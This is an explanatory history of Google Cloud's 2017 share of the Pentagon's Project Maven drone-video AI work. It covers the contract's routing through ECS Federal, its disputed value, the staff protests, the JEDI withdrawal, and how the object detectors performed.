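# Google Cloud's 2017 entry into the Pentagon's Project Maven under Diane Greene

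## What the Pentagon wanted and where Google Cloud stood in 2017

In September 2017 Google Cloud, the division of Google that rents out computing power and sells software to businesses, took a share of a US Defense Department contract to apply machine learning to video from surveillance drones. The work belonged to a Pentagon team nicknamed Project Maven, and Google's part in it was unannounced until March 2018. People still argue over the episode because of what Maven became. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people now use the software platform that grew out of the project, and that a senior Pentagon official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

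Palantir, not Google, makes that platform, but Google has since returned to military work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the department named Google among eight companies in agreements of 1 May 2026 on AI for classified networks. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that a research engineer at Google DeepMind resigned in October over Google's current military contracts.

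### Too much video to watch

In 2017 the Pentagon was struggling with the volume of video its drones collected. US forces relied heavily on drones in the campaign against ISIS, the armed group that had seized parts of Iraq and Syria. The drones' cameras recorded full-motion video, which is continuous and shows a narrow area in detail. (Wide-area motion imagery consists of repeated images of a very large area, such as a town, and lets analysts follow many moving objects at once.) Raw footage is little use to a commander until someone has turned it into intelligence and passed it to the people who need it, a process the military calls processing, exploitation and dissemination.

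Much of the work of analyzing drone footage was counting. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described analysts watching screens, counting cars or people, and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. One drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. Most of the data disappeared without anyone looking at it. The footage analysts did watch could be very valuable. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, they could run the recording back to see who had planted it, and where that person had come from and gone.

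The department had hired analysts as fast as it could for years, but hiring had not closed the gap. Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the intelligence official who would direct Maven, told a conference that year that adding another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible on the budgets the department had then. The department did not expect to save on salaries either. Thousands of people already worked on drone video, and Allen thought they would have plenty of harder analysis to do once software took over the counting.

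The department also started with video because AI experts in industry and universities had advised it to begin with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars seemed to fit. Allen, who admired the project, saw the limits of this reasoning, because the same footage can also help establish whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so whether US forces may lawfully attack that person.

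### Work's memo of 26 April 2017

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense and the department's second-ranking official, created the team in a short memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017). Work had served in the Obama administration and agreed to stay on through the change of president. He had built much of that administration's strategy for regaining a technological lead over Russia and China, which centred on AI. That April, Breaking Defense summarised his idea of military AI as a machine sorting data at high speed and a person making the decision.

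Work gave the team the broad objective of quickly turning the department's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence. Its much narrower first task was to field technology that would "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of full-motion video from tactical and mid-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against ISIS. Allen wrote that these drones included the small ScanEagle and the larger MQ-1C Gray Eagle and MQ-9 Reaper.

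He then assigned three jobs. The first was to organise a data-labelling effort and to develop, buy or modify algorithms. A model of this kind learns to recognise a truck from many images in which people have marked the trucks. By December 2017, according to Allen, people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. The second job was to work out what computing power the team needed and how to get it into use. The department had spent billions of dollars moving its work to the cloud, but nobody had designed that infrastructure for training neural networks, so Maven had to build its own clusters of graphics processors from scratch.

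The team's third job was to integrate its algorithms into "programs of record", the military's established and separately funded systems, in 90-day cycles that software developers call sprints. Ordinary defence procurement takes years and passes a product from one organisation to the next, but Work wanted the team to operate more like a software company, with users trying early versions while developers were still changing them.

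The initial algorithms were to raise alerts and perform object detection on video, which means marking where objects are in an image and assigning each one to a class. If the first sprints went well, the team would apply similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence. It was also to consolidate the AI projects already running there.

Work put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge of oversight and chose that office's director for defense intelligence (warfighter support) to lead the team. A steering group had senior members from the Joint Staff, the armed services and the department's general counsel, among others. The team reported directly to Work each month, and its first update was due on 1 May, five days after the memo.

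In the memo, Work tied the first task to a war in progress and listed more "actionable intelligence" among the benefits he expected. Although he did not mention weapons or target selection, anyone at Google who read the memo in 2017 would have known that the customer was an intelligence office supporting a combat campaign.

### Shanahan, Cukor and a white dot

Shanahan was the project's director. Marine Corps Col. Drew Cukor, an intelligence officer, ran it day to day and stayed until late 2021. They started with six people, none of whom was an expert in AI or even computer science.

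Cukor had long been unhappy with military software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes him in Afghanistan a few months after the September 2001 attacks, keeping the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drawing their connections in PowerPoint. A decade later he helped bring Palantir's data platform to Afghanistan, where it had 250 users within eight weeks. He was at the Pentagon by the time he thought of using AI on drone footage, and he took the idea to Work.

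Work liked it and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. This impressed Work, who gave his formal approval in April 2017. The demonstration showed that a small company could build a working detector cheaply, but it could hardly have shown much about performance on classified footage in bad light, at odd angles or from different heights.

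In July 2017 Cukor made the public case for the project at a technology conference. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* gives the fullest account of his remarks. Cukor said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects that the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against ISIS, and that the team would field algorithms by the end of the calendar year. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before.

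Cukor told the audience that the Pentagon could not do this alone. No ready-made "black box" existed, so someone had to assemble the parts, and "the only way to do that is with commercial partners alongside us." He described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a much larger container of software and hardware, which made buying one nothing like buying ammunition. The department already had a data-labeling company at work, was acquiring graphics processors, and was holding a competition to choose algorithm suppliers. Cukor also said the big internet companies were investing heavily in an "AI arms race," and he pointed out that Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, now called Google an AI company.

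By Allen's account, many technology companies had grown wary of national security work after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance and the election of Donald Trump, and others avoided Pentagon contracts because the process was too slow and painful. Cukor still courted them, and he had a larger purpose in doing so. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, describes a 2017 draft paper in which he argued that government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. He wanted defence spending to tie the young AI industry to the United States before it looked for customers in China.

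Manson also makes the more serious claim that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects as well as for surveillance. This deserves some caution because she bases it on interviews conducted years later, when Maven was already a targeting system and its founders had reason to present that as the plan all along. But it is compatible with what Cukor said in public in 2017. He told the July audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator, and that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Neither remark rules out a person choosing a target with the software's help.

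The team met its deadline. Its first algorithms reached intelligence analysts in early December 2017, although accounts of how useful they were differ sharply.

### Diane Greene and Google's place in the cloud market

The executive on Google's side was Diane Greene, an engineer known for selling technology to large companies. In 1998 she co-founded VMware, whose virtualization software lets one computer run several operating systems at once. The storage company EMC bought VMware in 2003, and Greene stayed on as chief executive. In August 2007 VMware raised more than $1 billion in a public share offering, according to *Adventures in entrepreneurship* (Shambora, 2008).

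Greene's time at VMware ended abruptly on 8 July 2008. VMware (2008) announced her "departure" and thanked her, but Shambora writes that she had clashed with EMC's executives, reportedly refused another position at VMware, and lost her job.

Greene joined Google's board in January 2012 and later that year founded bebop, a startup working on a platform for building business applications. On 19 November 2015 Google announced that it would buy bebop and put Greene in charge of a new unit combining its cloud and workplace products, as Darrow (2015) reported that day in *Google Names Diane Greene to Lead Its Cloud Business*. In January, Primack (2016) reported in *Google Paid $380 Million for Diane Greene’s Startup* that the price was $380 million, citing a regulatory filing. Alphabet (2017), in its proxy statement to shareholders, dates her start as a senior vice president of Google to December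 2015, when the purchase closed. She kept her board seat, so the head of Google's cloud unit was also a director of its parent company when the Maven work arrived.

Greene took over a weak business. Reuters' *Google appoints VMware co-founder to run cloud business* (2015) noted that cloud services brought in only a tiny part of Alphabet's revenue, and Darrow found that Google had made little headway with large firms. In her farewell post, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Greene wrote that the unit had begun with "only two significant customers and a collection of startups". As a departing executive, she had some reason to make the starting point look low, but the market figures don't look much better.

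The research firm Gartner tracks "infrastructure as a service", the renting out of basic computing power and storage. Gartner (2017) published its estimates for 2016 on 27 September 2017, the month Google joined Maven. Gartner (2018) published figures for 2017 and revised those for 2016 after changing how it sorted the data.

| Provider | 2016 share, as published in September 2017 | 2016 share, as revised in August 2018 | 2017 share |
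|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| Microsoft | 7.1% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| Alibaba | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Google | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Because of the revision, only the last two columns are comparable. They show Google growing quickly from a small base but falling further behind Microsoft, which gained 4.6 percentage points in 2017 to Google's 0.6. Amazon's revenue from these services that year was $12.2 billion, nearly sixteen times Google's $780 million.

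Greene's unit sold the office software G Suite as well as cloud infrastructure, and in February 2018 Google announced that its cloud business had taken in $1 billion in a quarter for the first time. In November 2018, *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down* (Vanian, 2018) reported that analysts still ranked the business behind Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon also had an advantage in Washington, where intelligence agencies had been arranging since 2013 to process classified material on its cloud. Google's strength was machine learning, which Cukor wanted to buy.

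### Timeline, April 2017 to March 2019

The last date below is the least certain. *The US Department of Defense aims at increasing drone effectiveness*, a brief case study by Best Practice AI, dates the end of Google's contract to March 2019, while Kraus gives only the year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2017 | Work signs the memo creating Project Maven |
| July 2017 | Cukor publicly sets out the 38 object classes and the year-end deadline |
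| September 2017 | Google Cloud takes a share of the Maven work through a contractor, ECS Federal |
| Early December 2017 | Maven fields its first algorithms |
| February 2018 | Google announces its first $1 billion quarter in cloud |
| March 2018 | Google's role becomes public |
| Mid-2018 | After a staff protest, Google decides not to renew the contract |
| 16 November 2018 | Greene announces that she will leave in January, with Thomas Kurian, formerly of Oracle, to succeed her |
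| March 2019 | Google's contract ends |

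## How the contract was won, routed and priced

Most public knowledge of the deal comes from a few internal Google emails of September 2017. The most useful is a short summary that Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, wrote for colleagues including Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published extracts the following May. Some later reports misattribute the summary. WinBuzzer (2018), for instance, attributed Black's figures to Li, who was on the email chain but wrote there about publicity.

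### The competition

Black described the deal as the end of a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". If five months is exact, the race began around the time Work signed his memo in late April, well before Cukor told an audience in July that the department was holding a competition.

A Google executive on the email chain wrote that Amazon had been in the running, and PBS News Hour named IBM and Microsoft as competitors too. According to the emails, Amazon's cloud division also "has some work loads" connected with Maven. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reported that the Pentagon declined to say whether Google was the only commercial partner. Why the department preferred Google for this share of the work is still guesswork, though it was plainly interested in the company. At a 2017 conference, Shanahan joked that Google didn't tell the Pentagon what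 it had, "unless anyone from Google wants to whisper in my ear later".

Eric Schmidt was both Alphabet's executive chairman and chair of the Defense Innovation Board when Google joined Maven, which raises an awkward question about the award. He had chaired the board since 2016 and remained Alphabet's executive chairman until early 2018. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, had created the board as a group of outside advisers to bring the Pentagon and Silicon Valley closer together. The board had pressed the Pentagon to adopt AI, comparing AI's importance to that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and had recommended closer collaboration with industry.

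According to minutes cited by Conger and Cameron, the board's members also played an "advisory role" on Maven, and people from its teams sat on an executive steering group that could give the project "rapid input". In July 2017, Schmidt and other members discussed the department's need for a clearinghouse for training data. Schmidt therefore chaired a board that was advising on Maven while a subsidiary of the company he also chaired was competing for the work.

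That is a conflict of interest on its face, but it isn't evidence that Schmidt helped Google win. Advising on training data is very different from choosing a supplier, and the quoted minutes don't show that Schmidt himself was on the steering group. He does not appear in the published extracts from Black's emails. Neither Conger and Cameron nor The Intercept, which also pointed to his place on the board, reported whether he recused himself from discussions of Maven.

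### Behind ECS Federal

Google had no contract with the Pentagon. "The contract is not direct with Google but through a partner (ECS)," Black wrote, referring to ECS Federal, a contractor in Fairfax, Virginia. Defense Daily later called Google the prime contractor, which contradicts Black's account. *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020), a study of federal procurement records, identifies ECS as the prime contractor.

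The arrangement probably left one public trace at the time. Army Contracting Command's *Award Notice for Machine Learning and Computer Vision Engineering Services effort* (2017) records an award of $36,902,295.99 to ECS Federal on 29 September 2017. Neither Maven nor Google appears in it, so the link is an inference, but the circumstantial evidence is good:

- The date and the subject both fit.
- ECS has been Maven's primary support contractor since that same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*.
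- The same Army command later awarded ECS three more Maven contracts, as the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) sets out. The number of one of them, which Poulson (2022), in *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, gives in full, starts with the same office code as the 2017 award.

Procurement notices that autumn showed that a Virginia company had sold the Army some computer vision services, but not who would build them.

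The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) described the routing as "obscuring the relationship from the public", and in June The Intercept wrote that Google had sought to conceal the contract. The routing alone is weak evidence that Google intended to hide it, because large technology companies often sell to the government through middlemen. Poulson found that Amazon's many cloud contracts with the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments ran almost entirely through them. ECS was one of the middlemen Amazon used.

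The deal's terms are much better evidence. "We have terms that prevent press releases from happening without our mutual consent," Black told her colleagues, adding that the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval". In another email that month, which The Intercept (2019) quoted, she worried that details would come out through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. "We will call tomorrow to reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar," she wrote.

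Black, however, warned that Google's part "will eventually get out", asked whether it would be better to release the news on Google's own terms, and thought the "buzz" might help. Li worried about how the press would treat the story, and Google made no announcement.

The Pentagon and ECS knew about Google's role, but the public and most Google employees did not. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that most staff outside the cloud unit were unaware of the contract until February 2018, five months after the company signed it, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. Reporters learned of the contract within weeks.

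Even then, the Pentagon refused a request from a reporter at The Intercept for records on Maven's use of Google technology, saying it had found 5,000 pages and would release none of them. In a December 2018 memo, Lisa Hershman, the department's acting chief management officer, classed the material as "critical infrastructure security information", which the law defines largely in terms of physical hazards such as explosives and pipelines. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all 5,000 pages needed to be withheld. Without the contract papers, outsiders have had to work out the price from emails and budget documents.

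### What the deal was worth

The published figures measure different things, and news reports have often treated them as rival estimates of a single sum.

| Figure | Who gave it, and when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Greene, to staff, between March and May 2018 | "The contract", with no period given |
| $15 million | Black, to colleagues, September 2017 | Google's share over 18 months |
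| $25–30 million | Black, same email | The whole deal, including Google's share |
| $36.9 million | Army Contracting Command, 29 September 2017 | The award to ECS Federal, probably for Maven |
| $250 million a year | Black, same email | Later spending, on either the whole programme or Google's part |

Black's figure of $15 million over 18 months works out at $10 million a year, a little over 1% of Gartner's estimate of Google's cloud infrastructure revenue in 2017. The $15 million is between 50% and 60% of Black's total for the deal, or about 41% of the Army's award to ECS. Her total is lower than the Army's. She was probably writing about a week before the award, so her total may have been an estimate, or the award may have covered work that she left out.

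Greene told a staff meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million, according to a New York Times report that The Intercept cited. That figure is harder to explain. It may refer to one year of Google's share, which was close to that amount, or to the money the government had committed by then, which federal records separate from what a contract could eventually pay.

Greene did not offer either explanation. On 8 June 2018 she told staff in an email, which Bloomberg News saw, that she had not always had accurate information about Maven and that the contract "actually was a different number". She did not say what the number was. Quartz, citing internal emails that Gizmodo had obtained, put it at $15 million or more. No documented explanation reconciles the $9 million with the $15 million, so it is sensible to drop the $9 million figure. Black's $15 million is the best available figure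 for Google's share, though it comes from a sales executive's summary at the start of the work and not from a record of what Google received.

Greene also wrote in the email that she regretted not correcting the wrong figure sooner. She explained that she had held off because "the sense was" that a correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

The $250 million figure has caused the most confusion. The Intercept reported that Google expected its revenue from military drone AI to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year. Others, including Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*, repeated the figure as the expected value of Google's deal. Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." "Spend" and "budgeted" more naturally describe the customer's money, and "this program" in her next sentence seems to mean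 Maven itself. The line can also be read as a forecast of Google's revenue, because it comes straight after Google's share in an email about what Google had won.

Maven's later budgets favour the second reading. The annual defence bill gave the project $16 million for fiscal 2018 and $93.1 million for fiscal 2019, according to *Pentagon’s Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018). For fiscal 2020 the Pentagon requested about $250 million, made up of $221.2 million for research, $20.8 million for operations and $8.2 million for procurement (Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, 2019). It requested $250.1 million for fiscal 2021 (Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, 2020). Defense Daily reported that Congress funded Maven at $221 million in fiscal 2020 and that House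 and Senate negotiators agreed to the $250 million request for 2021.

No sales team would have planned on earning $250 million a year from Maven, because that would have taken the project's entire budget at its height and left nothing for ECS or any other supplier.

The match between Black's number and the later budgets may be partly coincidence. The budget documents came more than a year after her email and don't show what she had been told in 2017. As late as February 2019, the Pentagon was planning to cut Maven's research money to about $45 million in fiscal 2021, so it had no settled plan to spend $250 million every year. Even so, her figure makes much more sense as the size of the whole programme.

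Google still had reason to expect growth. If it had kept 50% to 60% of a programme worth $250 million a year, it would have earned $125 million to $150 million annually. That is probably far too high, because Maven's later money went to many companies. Poulson lists more than twenty subcontractors on one ECS contract from 2018, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Palantir. The Intercept was probably wrong about the $250 million but right that Google's sales staff saw the first contract as a small beginning.

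### Why Google Cloud wanted it

The fee was small for a company of Google's size, and Google was more attracted by the rest of the government's computing business. According to Bloomberg News, Greene had put federal contracts at the centre of her strategy because federal agencies are among the biggest spenders on corporate computing and were starting to move to the cloud. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes Maven as part of her push into a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

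Black wrote in her summary that Maven was "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about "moving DOD aggressively to the cloud". The memo was not among the leaked emails, but The Intercept took it to concern the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a plan to buy cloud computing for the whole department. This is likely, because the Pentagon had announced JEDI the day before.

JEDI was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That is up to $1 billion a year on average, a hundred times Google's annual income from Maven. The winner was guaranteed only $1 million over two years, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer, whom Poulson quotes. But even a modest fraction of the $10 billion would have greatly strengthened Google's position in a market where it held about 3%.

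Google wasn't ready to compete for all government cloud contracts. Before a cloud provider can hold government data, officials have to approve its systems for data of that sensitivity. Google reached the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for such approvals, in March 2018. Bloomberg News describes that level as the requirement for almost 80% of government cloud contracts. Amazon and Microsoft already had the "High" level and ran separate clouds for government customers. They also sold products designed to hold information classified as secret, while Google had nothing similar, as Conger and Cameron pointed out.

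Maven looked likely to help with this. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". The sales team, at least, seems to have valued the approval more than the $15 million. The approval would have outlasted the contract and made others possible.

On 1 June 2018 Greene told cloud staff that the Maven work would end in March 2019 with no follow-on. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces Gizmodo's report of the meeting, which was based on three people's accounts. According to them, Greene said that Google had decided to pursue Maven when it was seeking military work more aggressively, and that it would not choose to do so now because the backlash had been terrible for the company.

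The remark supports what Black's emails suggest about 2017, but it is less convincing as a description of June 2018. Fortune noted in its report on the same meeting that Greene's division was still pushing for JEDI.

### The air gap and the withdrawal from JEDI

Early in 2018 an influential group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap, according to four current and former employees who spoke to Bloomberg News. The engineers, whom colleagues came to call the "Group of Nine", objected to helping the government wage war. An air gap physically separates one customer's computers from others on a network, whereas an ordinary commercial cloud may store many customers' data on the same machines. Security experts disagree about how much protection it adds, but national security agencies want it, and Google would probably have needed something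 like it to win parts of JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud computing contract.

It isn't clear how much the refusal achieved. One person told Bloomberg News that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, while another said only that the group had reduced its scope. The feature was not very hard to build, so Google could have assigned it to other engineers. The refusal may have mattered more as an example to other staff, since the employees who described it called it a catalyst for the larger protests against Maven.

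On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes its statement, which said that Google "couldn't be assured" the contract would fit its AI Principles and that parts of the contract were outside its current government certifications. The principles, issued in June, rule out AI for weapons. Firstpost noted that Google still had only "moderate" clearance, so a year of fast-tracking had not brought it level with Amazon and Microsoft.

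The ethical reason had some basis. Data Center Knowledge pointed out that the Pentagon's statement of objectives for JEDI had presented the cloud as a way for "warfighters" to make decisions at "mission-speed". But Google evidently did not object to every part of JEDI. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (pbokelly, 2018) excerpts a Bloomberg report in which a Google spokesman said the company would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if the Pentagon had opened the contract to several vendors.

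Poulson thinks Google was mainly sparing itself embarrassment, because it lacked the certifications and Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win the award. Microsoft won it in October 2019. The certifications are the stronger explanation, since without them Google could not have carried out the whole contract, whatever its principles allowed. Google now has access to classified networks under a 2026 agreement that, according to Fortune (2026), covers "any lawful purpose".

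## What Google built for Maven

Google was one of several suppliers, and most public descriptions of Maven's software cover the whole project. The Pentagon also hired Clarifai, a New York startup, according to BloombergQuint's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. On 24 October 2017, a month after Google joined, the project held an industry day in Maryland as part of its search for partners, according to Pellerin's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. But anyone building an object detector has to follow roughly the same steps.

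### From footage to marked objects

Developers first split the video into still images, or frames. People draw a box around each object of interest in a sample of the frames and choose its class from a fixed list. Developers then use the labelled frames to train a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. During training, software compares the network's boxes and classes with the ones people supplied, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over all the labelled frames.

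After training, the developers run the model on new footage. For each frame it produces boxes, each with a class and a score for how well the image fits that class. Boxes that score above a threshold appear on the analyst's screen, and the analyst accepts, corrects or ignores them. Corrections can become new training examples.

A detector needs many examples because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, or in a lower-quality image. Allen wrote that the team hoped to go from 150,000 labelled images in December 2017 to one million by the end of January 2018.

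Google arranged some labelling of its own. Citing internal emails, The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google sent raw images and instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that splits large jobs into small tasks and pays people online to do them. The workers identified buildings, trees and other objects. The effort began to show results within a month as Google's engineers improved the guidelines.

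The workers did not know the job was for Google or the military. Will Pleskow, an account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed this and said most customers stayed anonymous. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. Such sites pay as little as $1 an hour. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have the right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial.

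### How often the detections were right

A detector can mark something that isn't there, or it can miss something that is. A single figure for "accuracy" can hide either fault, so engineers use two measures:

- **Precision** is the number of correct marks divided by all the marks the model made.
- **Recall** is the number of correct marks divided by all the real objects in the footage.

In an invented example, some footage contains 200 vehicles. The model finds 150 of them but also puts 170 false marks on rocks, sheds and shadows. Of its 320 marks, 150 are correct, so its precision is 47%. Its recall is 150/200, or 75%. An analyst would have to dismiss more than half the marks and still look for the 50 vehicles the model missed. Raising the threshold would remove false marks but also some correct ones. If 120 correct marks and 40 false ones remained, precision would rise to 75% and recall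 would fall to 60%.

Katrina Manson found that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to Kraus's review of her book. That puts precision below 50%, much as in the example, but leaves recall unknown. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, likewise describes many false detections and an accuracy of about 50%. The software also struggled to tell men, women and children apart.

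Shanahan gave a more positive account at the time. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time within a few days of its first use on video from a ScanEagle drone, and about 80% of the time just over a week into the trial. The team had updated the algorithm six times in about eight days.

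Shanahan's 80% figure and Manson's finding could both be true. If he meant the share of real objects that the software recognised, the figure was closer to recall, and the hypothetical model above scores nearly as high on recall even though most of its marks are false. But the figure came from the project's director in Maven's first month of use, and the article does not explain how the team measured success. The Intercept was still asking for Maven's false positive rate in March 2019.

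A published rate of false marks would need an explanation of whether the evaluators counted frames or objects. At 30 frames a second, a rock that the model mistakes for a car can produce 300 false marks in ten seconds if they count frames, or one if they count objects.

The two accounts also differ on where the first deployment took place. Government Executive places it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, while Kraus places it in Somalia. Somalia is more likely, because the Government Executive article also says the terrain differed from that in the training footage, which drones had recorded in the Middle East. Shanahan said the differences could include scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. A model trained on one landscape often makes more mistakes in another, which may partly explain the poor start.

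The special operations troops who received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Detections like that can make a detector worth having despite many false alarms, provided that analysts can dismiss the false alarms quickly and don't start ignoring everything it marks.

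Maven had problems beyond bad detections. According to the Modern War Institute, its staff had expected to concentrate on finding the best algorithms, but fitting those algorithms into older military systems caused many technical problems. The first naval special warfare teams to try them were unimpressed, though they saw potential. Allen, however, wrote in December 2017 that military users were strongly praising the technology. The later accounts deserve more weight because they describe particular units and failures.

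We can probably learn little about Google's own models from these results. Google had joined only about ten weeks before the December deployment and was still having images labelled in October. Its internal timeline, which The Intercept obtained, scheduled the main user testing by Air Force analysts to begin in June 2018. The software that special operations troops tried in 2017 therefore most likely came from other suppliers, though Google may have contributed something early.

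### TensorFlow and what Google added to it

When Google's role became public in March 2018, a company spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the work was a pilot in which Google supplied "open source TensorFlow APIs" to help recognize objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

TensorFlow is Google's free software library for building and running machine-learning models. Its API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands that programmers use in their own code to define a neural network, train it on examples and run it on new images. A programmer still needs a suitably trained model to find a truck in drone video. Ready-made detectors for TensorFlow existed in 2017, but their developers had generally trained them on ordinary photographs, which show a car's wheels and doors,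 whereas a car seen from a drone may look like a small pale rectangle.

Building a useful military detector requires choosing the classes, labeling suitable footage, training a model on it, testing the results with analysts and connecting the model to the screens they use. Google did much of this work. It commissioned labels, and The Intercept (2018) reported that a team drawn from several parts of the company was developing deep learning technology (neural networks with many layers) to help analysts interpret drone imagery. According to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative*, Google built its Maven software on TensorFlow.

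The internal timeline shows that Google worked closely with its customer. In the third week of October 2017, Shanahan visited Google's Advanced Solutions Lab and met 50 members of the project team. On 27 October a group from Google Cloud went to Beale Air Force Base, a major centre for drone operations, to meet the Air Force analysts who would be "the end users of our technology". Google's engineers kept working with the military on the product, including its user interface.

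Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that, according to other emails, at least ten Google employees were assigned to Maven. This is compatible with the figure of 50, which may have included people who worked on Maven part-time or for other organisations.

The timeline gives the initial technical focus as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". Tracking means linking detections across frames so that the software treats them as one moving object. Google was also considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases" that its customers had raised.

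Google's statement was accurate in its details but gave a poor idea of the work. "Pilot" was a fair word for an 18-month contract in a project that the Pentagon treated as a trial of AI. The claim about unclassified data is also plausible, at least for the training images, because Google could hardly have sent classified ones to anonymous workers around the world. But anyone could download TensorFlow for free. The Pentagon was paying Google millions of dollars for its engineers to turn the library into a product for a particular group of military users, which the statement left out.

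### Full-motion video or whole towns

Work's memo assigned Maven to process full-motion video. In an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, reproduced by IT-Online (2018), thousands of Google employees instead called the project "a customised AI surveillance engine" that used wide-area motion imagery. The difference matters because a system using wide-area imagery could follow traffic across a whole town, making it a much more powerful means of surveillance.

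The employees were probably right about Google's part. The emails behind The Intercept's report on the crowd workers identify the pictures that Google sent for labelling as wide-area motion imagery. (The Intercept calls them satellite images, although cameras on aircraft usually produce imagery of this kind.)

Maven as a whole was heading the same way. In December 2017 Shanahan said that after ordinary video from Predator and Reaper drones, the team planned to apply its algorithms to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on a Reaper that can view entire towns. He called this "the PhD-level problem that we have up next". A vehicle in such a picture may be only a few pixels across, which gives the detector little detail. The pictures also come less often than ordinary video frames, so a car can travel some distance between them and is harder to track.

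The simplest explanation is that Maven started with full-motion video from other suppliers while Google began on the harder wide-area problem. That would also explain why Google's testing came much later. Whether Google also worked on full-motion video is unclear. In its March 2018 statement, Google mentioned only "object recognition", and Kraus does not specify which kind of footage its algorithms processed in the field.

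### A "Google Earth" for the Pentagon

According to Quartz, emails that Gizmodo obtained in 2018 show that Google also pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would cover an entire city. The reports do not name the city. Users would be able to monitor vehicles, people and large crowds in "near-real time", and click on a building to "see everything associated with it".

Besides a detector, such a tool needs tracking software to join detections into paths, and this software can easily confuse two cars that pass close to each other. Other software has to convert each position in the picture into map coordinates and store the paths by place and time, so that a click on a building can call up every path that begins or ends there. Maven had some of the mapping by December 2017. Shanahan said the team had paired its algorithms with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps application that displayed detected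 objects on a map.

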